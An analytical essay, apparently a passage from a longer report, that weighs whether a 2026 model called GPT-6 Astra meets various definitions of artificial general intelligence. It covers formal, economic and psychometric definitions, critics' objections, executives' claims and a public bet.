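Some of the tasks should last for weeks and reward improvement. For example, an agent could do the same company's accounts every month alongside a copy of itself with its memory reset. Snorkel AI lists a Continual Learning Bench that measures improvement over a sequence of related tasks. This is a start, but a benchmark's sequence of tasks is still much shorter than a job.

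A human baseline for this would take 1,200 working weeks, or about 25 years of one person's labour, if three people spent a week on each of 400 tasks. Developers would also learn a lot about the tasks from the first round of testing, so the next round would need new ones.

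## Do the systems of 2026 count as artificial general intelligence?

In September 2026, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive both said that AGI had arrived, referring to GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Researchers have proposed several definitions over the past twenty years. Astra meets some of them but not others, and one sets no threshold for AGI.

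### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the best-known formal definition in 2007, in "Universal Intelligence". They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measure it with

Υ(π) = Σ over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy. μ is one environment, such as a game or a simulated shop, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments have a small K and a large weight. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

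Suppose a 3-bit program could produce a machine with two levers, where only the left one ever gives a reward. This environment has a weight of 2⁻³, so an agent that masters it and fails everywhere else scores 0.125. Another agent fails at the levers but collects 90% of the reward in 1,000 environments that each need a 15-bit program. It scores 1,000 × 0.9 × 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.027. The example is artificial, because an agent that can handle 1,000 harder environments would presumably work out the levers. But it shows how heavily the formula favours simple environments over complex ones such as running a company.

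Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because E is infinite, no program can find the shortest program for every environment, and K changes with the programming language. Researchers can only estimate it by testing agents on a sample of environments. AGI Society mentions one attempt, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments automatically and can test agents of very different speeds.

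Astra would probably do well on a test of this kind, because it needed fewer moves than people in most of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. But the formula sets no threshold of Υ above which an agent counts as generally intelligent. It could show that Astra is more intelligent than GPT-4, and perhaps by how much, but not that AGI has arrived.

### Learning as efficiently as a person

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The idea goes back to 2019, when its co-founder François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough data can train a system to do almost anything. On this view, a system's intelligence depends on how efficiently it learns something new.

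The verdict then depends on which resource is measured. Astra used moves more efficiently than people did when learning the games, but it cost about ten times as much per solved game. Models compare far worse with people on the amount of text they take in. A person who took in 30,000 words a day would have encountered about 220 million by the age of 20, and a model pretrained on even one trillion tokens has processed over 3,000 times as many.

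Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks this last comparison disqualifies current systems. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) quotes him as saying that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. That is a strange requirement for AGI, since no human meets it either. A weaker requirement, that a system learn from about as much text as a person does, is easier to defend, though one could reply that evolution did much of a person's learning in advance and that pretraining does the same for a model.

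Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, reject efficiency as a criterion. In a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous, they argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but if both took up Go, most people would expect the one who needed a year to learn it faster, and Chollet's definition is about learning something new.

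ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. Its definition includes the word "any", and although Astra can learn a seven-minute game very efficiently, nobody has shown that it can learn a trade that way. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

### Breadth and level

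Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) rates systems on how many kinds of task they can do and, separately, on how well they do them, instead of setting a single threshold. A general system is "emerging" if it performs about as well as an unskilled person and "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult. Three higher levels correspond to the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile and performance beyond every human. The framework covers cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones. It placed ChatGPT at the emerging level.

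A system reaches a level only if it performs that well on most tasks, so a few excellent results don't raise its level. On a test of ten kinds of office work, for example, a system might beat 99% of skilled people at four and only 30% at the other six. Its average percentile would be 57.6, but it would not be a competent AGI because it would fall below the median in most of the work.

Astra is at least an emerging AGI by this framework, and it is probably well beyond that level in mathematics and programming. Whether it is competent depends on how it compares with skilled people across a representative sample of cognitive tasks, and nobody has published such a comparison. Its weak results on long computer tasks and financial spreadsheets make it hard to conclude with confidence that it is competent.

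Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, also treats breadth and level as independent. He told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. He concludes, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He and Peter Norvig made the same case in 2023 in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was far slower and less reliable than later computers but could already run any kind of program.

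Agüera y Arcas attributes the models' breadth to learning to predict the next word. This requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so he suggests that any system that masters language gains a much broader capacity. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still be able to do mathematics and play chess, but he thinks language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning.

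Almost everyone would agree that language models are broad in this sense. But if breadth is enough to count as AGI, the claim that AGI has arrived implies very little about what the system can do. ENIAC, for example, was a general-purpose computer, but nobody in 1945 could have used it to edit a photograph.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is the hardest of the company's definitions for Astra to meet. Much economically valuable work is physical, including building, nursing and cooking, and Astra has no body. Even in OpenAI's research department, agents completed only 35% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

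Critics also object to the standard. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the Australian magazine Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Care and ethical judgement may count for little under this standard because they are badly paid.

Another problem is that a system's share of work by value can change when prices do. Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year each on bookkeeping and nursing, and an AI system outperforms people at bookkeeping only. Bookkeeping is half of this work by value. Competition then lowers the price of bookkeeping until the country spends only $5 billion a year on it, while spending on nursing stays the same. The system's share falls to less than 5%, although its abilities haven't changed. A company could fix this by measuring against the economy of a particular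 year, but the charter doesn't mention one.

OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans this means, at what tasks, and with what tools and memory. According to Information Age, Sam Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before Astra's launch, but also suggested that it was "sort of" here or at least close.

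### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They say they are not trying to measure economic value. Their list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

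| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tests are easy for people, such as retelling a story after a delay, noticing what is wrong with a picture, keeping to a musical beat and moving a mouse pointer quickly. GPT-5 lost points on retrieval mainly because that ability includes recalling facts without making any up.

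The framework is unusually concrete, but it shares a limitation with the intelligence tests it is based on. Psychologists design these tests to show how people differ, so the tests may barely cover abilities that every healthy adult has. One such ability could be sticking with a job for months and gradually getting better at it. A model might therefore score 100 and still lack one of these abilities.

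In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra would surely score higher than GPT-5 on reasoning, which includes inferring unstated rules from feedback, a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 requires. Its score for storage is less certain, because the framework requires new memories that last and Astra's weights don't change in use. A strict tester would still give it a zero for storage, though one who accepted notes in the harness would give it some credit. With a zero for storage and full marks for everything else, its total would be 90.

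### How to combine the scores

GPT-5's 57% is an arithmetic mean, in which a strength makes up for a weakness elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence needs balance and uses a family of means that can be more or less forgiving:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The values s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of full marks, and p controls how much a strength can compensate for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so it is zero if any score is zero. The last column below shows what the formula would give if GPT-5 scored 1 out of 10 for memory storage.

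| Mean | p | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 1 point for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 57% | 58% |
| In between | 0.5 | 49% | 54% |
| Geometric | 0 | 0% | 49% |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0% | 37% |

"A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI" averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, based on an earlier total of 58%.

The geometric mean reflects the fact that strength in one ability can't always make up for the lack of another. An employee who forgot everything overnight could not compensate with mathematical talent. But a single point for storage raises the geometric mean from 0% to 49%, which is implausibly large for such a small improvement in memory. A deaf adult who scored 0 for auditory processing and 10 for everything else would also get a geometric mean of 0%, and about 36% under the coherence paper's averaging method, even though nobody would conclude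 that she lacks general intelligence.

A fixed formula treats deafness and amnesia alike because each produces one zero, but amnesia prevents more kinds of work. A deaf accountant can still learn her job by reading, while an accountant who can't store new memories will struggle with most work that lasts longer than a day. Testers would therefore judge a system's generality better by checking how many tasks each gap rules out than by looking for the right average.

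GPT-5 isn't AGI by this definition whichever mean the tester chooses, because every mean in the table reaches 100% only if all ten scores are perfect. The choice does affect estimates of how far GPT-5 is from AGI, such as Khoja and Hiscott's statement that it is "roughly halfway to AGI". Even with the arithmetic mean, GPT-5's 57 points may not represent half the effort needed to reach AGI, because nobody knows whether the remaining 43 will be as easy to gain.

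### Judging a machine as we judge people

Chen and colleagues think definitions like these ask too much. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and argue mainly that we shouldn't hold machines to a stricter standard than people. We can't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand anything, so we infer it from what they do, how they talk and which problems they solve. Chen and colleagues think the same evidence should count for a machine.

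Several popular objections fail by this test. Erika Johnson, writing for the authors' university, reports their view that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike design or superhuman ability. No individual human is perfect or knows every subject. If making false statements disqualified a system, people with false memories wouldn't qualify either.

Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers in San Diego reported that judges had taken GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which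 almost no one makes. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models have reached the first two tiers, which is more than we ask of most people.

The fairness argument is a good reply to anyone who expects far more of a machine than of a person, but it gives weaker support for inferring general ability from a few achievements. When a student wins a gold medal in mathematics, we assume she could also learn to fill in an expense claim, because such abilities usually go together in people. They often don't in models. Astra solved almost all the problems in a collection of research-level mathematics but completed under a sixth of the tasks in a test of financial modelling. The same medal is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a student, and it isn't a double standard to ask the model to show more.

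Another problem, raised in the philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), is that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A twelve-year-old clearly has general intelligence, but she falls short of doing almost all the cognitive tasks that adults do. The fairness argument gives good support to the claim that language models have some degree of general intelligence, as a child does, but much less to the claim that they meet the definition with which Chen and colleagues began.

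### The same behaviour from a different process

In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a classic experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from those without. The pigeons also classified new photographs correctly, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people.

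Loru and colleagues had people and language models rate the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The two groups' final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, citing the uncertainty. The models tended to give confident ratings anyway, even when the material included a warning that the evidence was uncertain.

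This is good evidence that the models were doing something different, but the researchers discovered the difference by observing behaviour. Chen and colleagues could accept the whole study and reply that testers should include cases with little evidence, and that many people are overconfident too. A difference in process that never affected behaviour would be much harder to count against a model.

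Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term AGI. They write, citing Legg and Hutter, that it originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments. They also list autonomous goal-directed behaviour among the original standards, but Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't require an agent to choose its own goals, because the environment supplies the reward.

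The history of the term supports both sides. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that it became popular around 2000 among computer scientists who thought their field was spending too much effort on systems built for a single task, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Compared with Deep Blue, any modern chatbot is general. But the researchers who used the term also hoped to build machines that could really think, and a chatbot from 2023 is not obviously what they had in mind.

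Some of the evidence in the reply is now out of date. The reply describes language models as brittle when they face something new, but seven months later Astra worked out dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed. It also cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That figure depends on how quickly companies adopt AI and how much the affected tasks are worth, so it is weak evidence of what a model can do. The reply also objects that models depend heavily on people to set their tasks and check their work, which is still true for most uses.

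### Whether origins matter

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the starting definition. In a comment on Daily Nous, he imagines a look-up table that lists a suitable reply to everything a person might type. The table could complete any task done through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence can't consist in doing the tasks.

Maudlin accepts that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour. But the inference also relies on our knowing that they have human brains and probably work much as we do. He compares it to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if the shopper learned that a large industry had been making convincing fakes. Engineers have trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing to produce humanlike text, so such text from a model is weaker evidence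 of intelligence. He would find the inference more plausible for an alien made of silicon, because it would presumably have evolved.

An article in Tech Policy Press similarly complains that the AI industry has turned an old philosophical test into a design goal and now builds systems to produce the outward signs of thought.

The look-up table is a sound objection to a definition, but it doesn't explain any actual model. Even if people could type only 100 characters, chosen from a set of 30, the table would need about 10¹⁴⁸ entries, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Maudlin grants that such a table is impossible but calls this beside the point, since he only needs to show that good output without intelligence is conceivable. The impossibility matters a great deal for the practical question, because a model that can't have stored its replies to new questions must compute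 them, and a good explanation has to cover how it does so.

His point about origins is strongest where a model partly resembles the table. Some models could reproduce memorized fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified, so their success on those problems proves little. A correct answer to a problem written after the model was trained is much better evidence. What we know about a model's training should therefore raise or lower our trust in particular results, but it doesn't justify ignoring all of them.

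When another reader asked whether any level of performance would persuade him, Maudlin said that output alone never could. In *Human mind and LLMs only one is a black box*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) sets a condition that a model could meet, at least in theory. There would have to be evidence that the known mechanism alone can't fully account for the model's behaviour. But that mechanism is a very long series of multiplications and additions. It accounts for everything a model does in the same way that chemistry accounts for everything a brain does, and few people think chemistry rules out human intelligence. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says researchers have no detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

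### What people claimed in September 2026

In spring 2026, Greg Brockman said that the debate about how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He was more careful about the term at Astra's launch, where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might later date its creation to about that time and perhaps to that model, as Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In an interview that AGI Society quotes, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

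Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared without qualification in a post on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. The post also mentioned the Nvidia hardware that OpenAI had used for training and the 400,000 Nvidia chips still to come. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such announcement of the year.

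Both men have a financial interest in the claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't make the claim false. Walsh was also confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, a prediction anyone can check.

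The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These tests include Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain, and the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For the first two, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and nobody had tested Astra on several of the abilities that such tests cover.

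AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, the Navier-Stokes problem. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and verify it. If the proof is correct, it is evidence of how far OpenAI's methods can go, but Astra shouldn't get the credit for finding it.

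Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, was not convinced by Astra. He told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is odd, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can do, but faster, would be AGI by most definitions. He also considers the human level an arbitrary point on the way to something greater, which may be why he isn't very impressed by matching it.

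Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* takes the opposite view. In August 2025, Forrester had defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. It now says that Astra meets the first of its four stages of AGI, although "the learning dies with the run". However, the first stage only requires a system to work in one domain under close supervision. A system could meet it without being autonomous or working across domains, the two requirements that made the original definition demanding.

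### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also pointed to a list of ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

In Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage bets that AI systems will be able to do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 if he loses. At these odds, Brundage's side of the bet is worth taking only for someone who thinks the chance of success is above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%.

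Ordinary people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning to play a new video game. But three of them require writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage objected that these three come close to superintelligence. The scoring rule strengthens the objection, because a system must do eight of the ten tasks and therefore at least one of these three. Brundage would lose the bet if the best system could do everything a typical adult can do but none of these three tasks.

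The tasks still have advantages. Marcus and Brundage set them well before Astra's release, a panel of judges will decide whether a system passes, and almost nobody could dismiss what a passing system had done. But a system that failed might still be AGI by most of the other definitions, including the one that Marcus signed with Hendrycks.

### Words and facts

One way to separate the disagreements is to ask whether two people would still disagree if they knew everything a system can do. Agüera y Arcas and Bach probably would. Both know that language models are broad and needed a vast amount of text, but they differ over whether needing that much text affects whether a system counts as "general". Walsh and Brockman might stop disagreeing if somebody tested Astra on a large, fair sample of the things an eight-year-old can do, because one of them would have to reconsider.

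| Definition | Evidence in late 2026 | Verdict | Disagreement over words | Disagreement over facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable environments | Astra learns many small, unfamiliar games quickly | None, because the formula has no threshold | How high a score has to be | How well models do in environments far from any they trained on |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently as by a person | Fewer moves than people in short games, but far more text and money | Not shown | Whether pretraining counts as part of the cost | Whether fast learning extends to skills that take months |
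| Agüera y Arcas: broad ability at any level | Models handle an open-ended range of requests | Met, since about 2023 | Whether breadth is enough | Very little |
| DeepMind: "competent" level, the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Excellent at mathematics and code, weak at long office tasks | Uncertain | Which tasks belong in the sample | How models compare with skilled people across that sample |
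| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No physical work, and many failures on tasks of several hours | Not met | Whether economic value should decide | Very little for now |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten human abilities | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new memories | Not met by GPT-5, and unlikely for Astra | Whether notes in a harness count as memory | How later models would score |
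| Chen and colleagues: almost all cognitive tasks, judged as we judge people | Expert results in many fields, with large gaps elsewhere | Met according to its authors, doubtful if "almost all" is taken literally | Whether behaviour is enough, and how much a child's general intelligence counts | How large the gaps are |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Open until the end of 2027 | Not yet decided | Whether prize-winning work belongs in a test of AGI | Whether a system will do eight of them in time |
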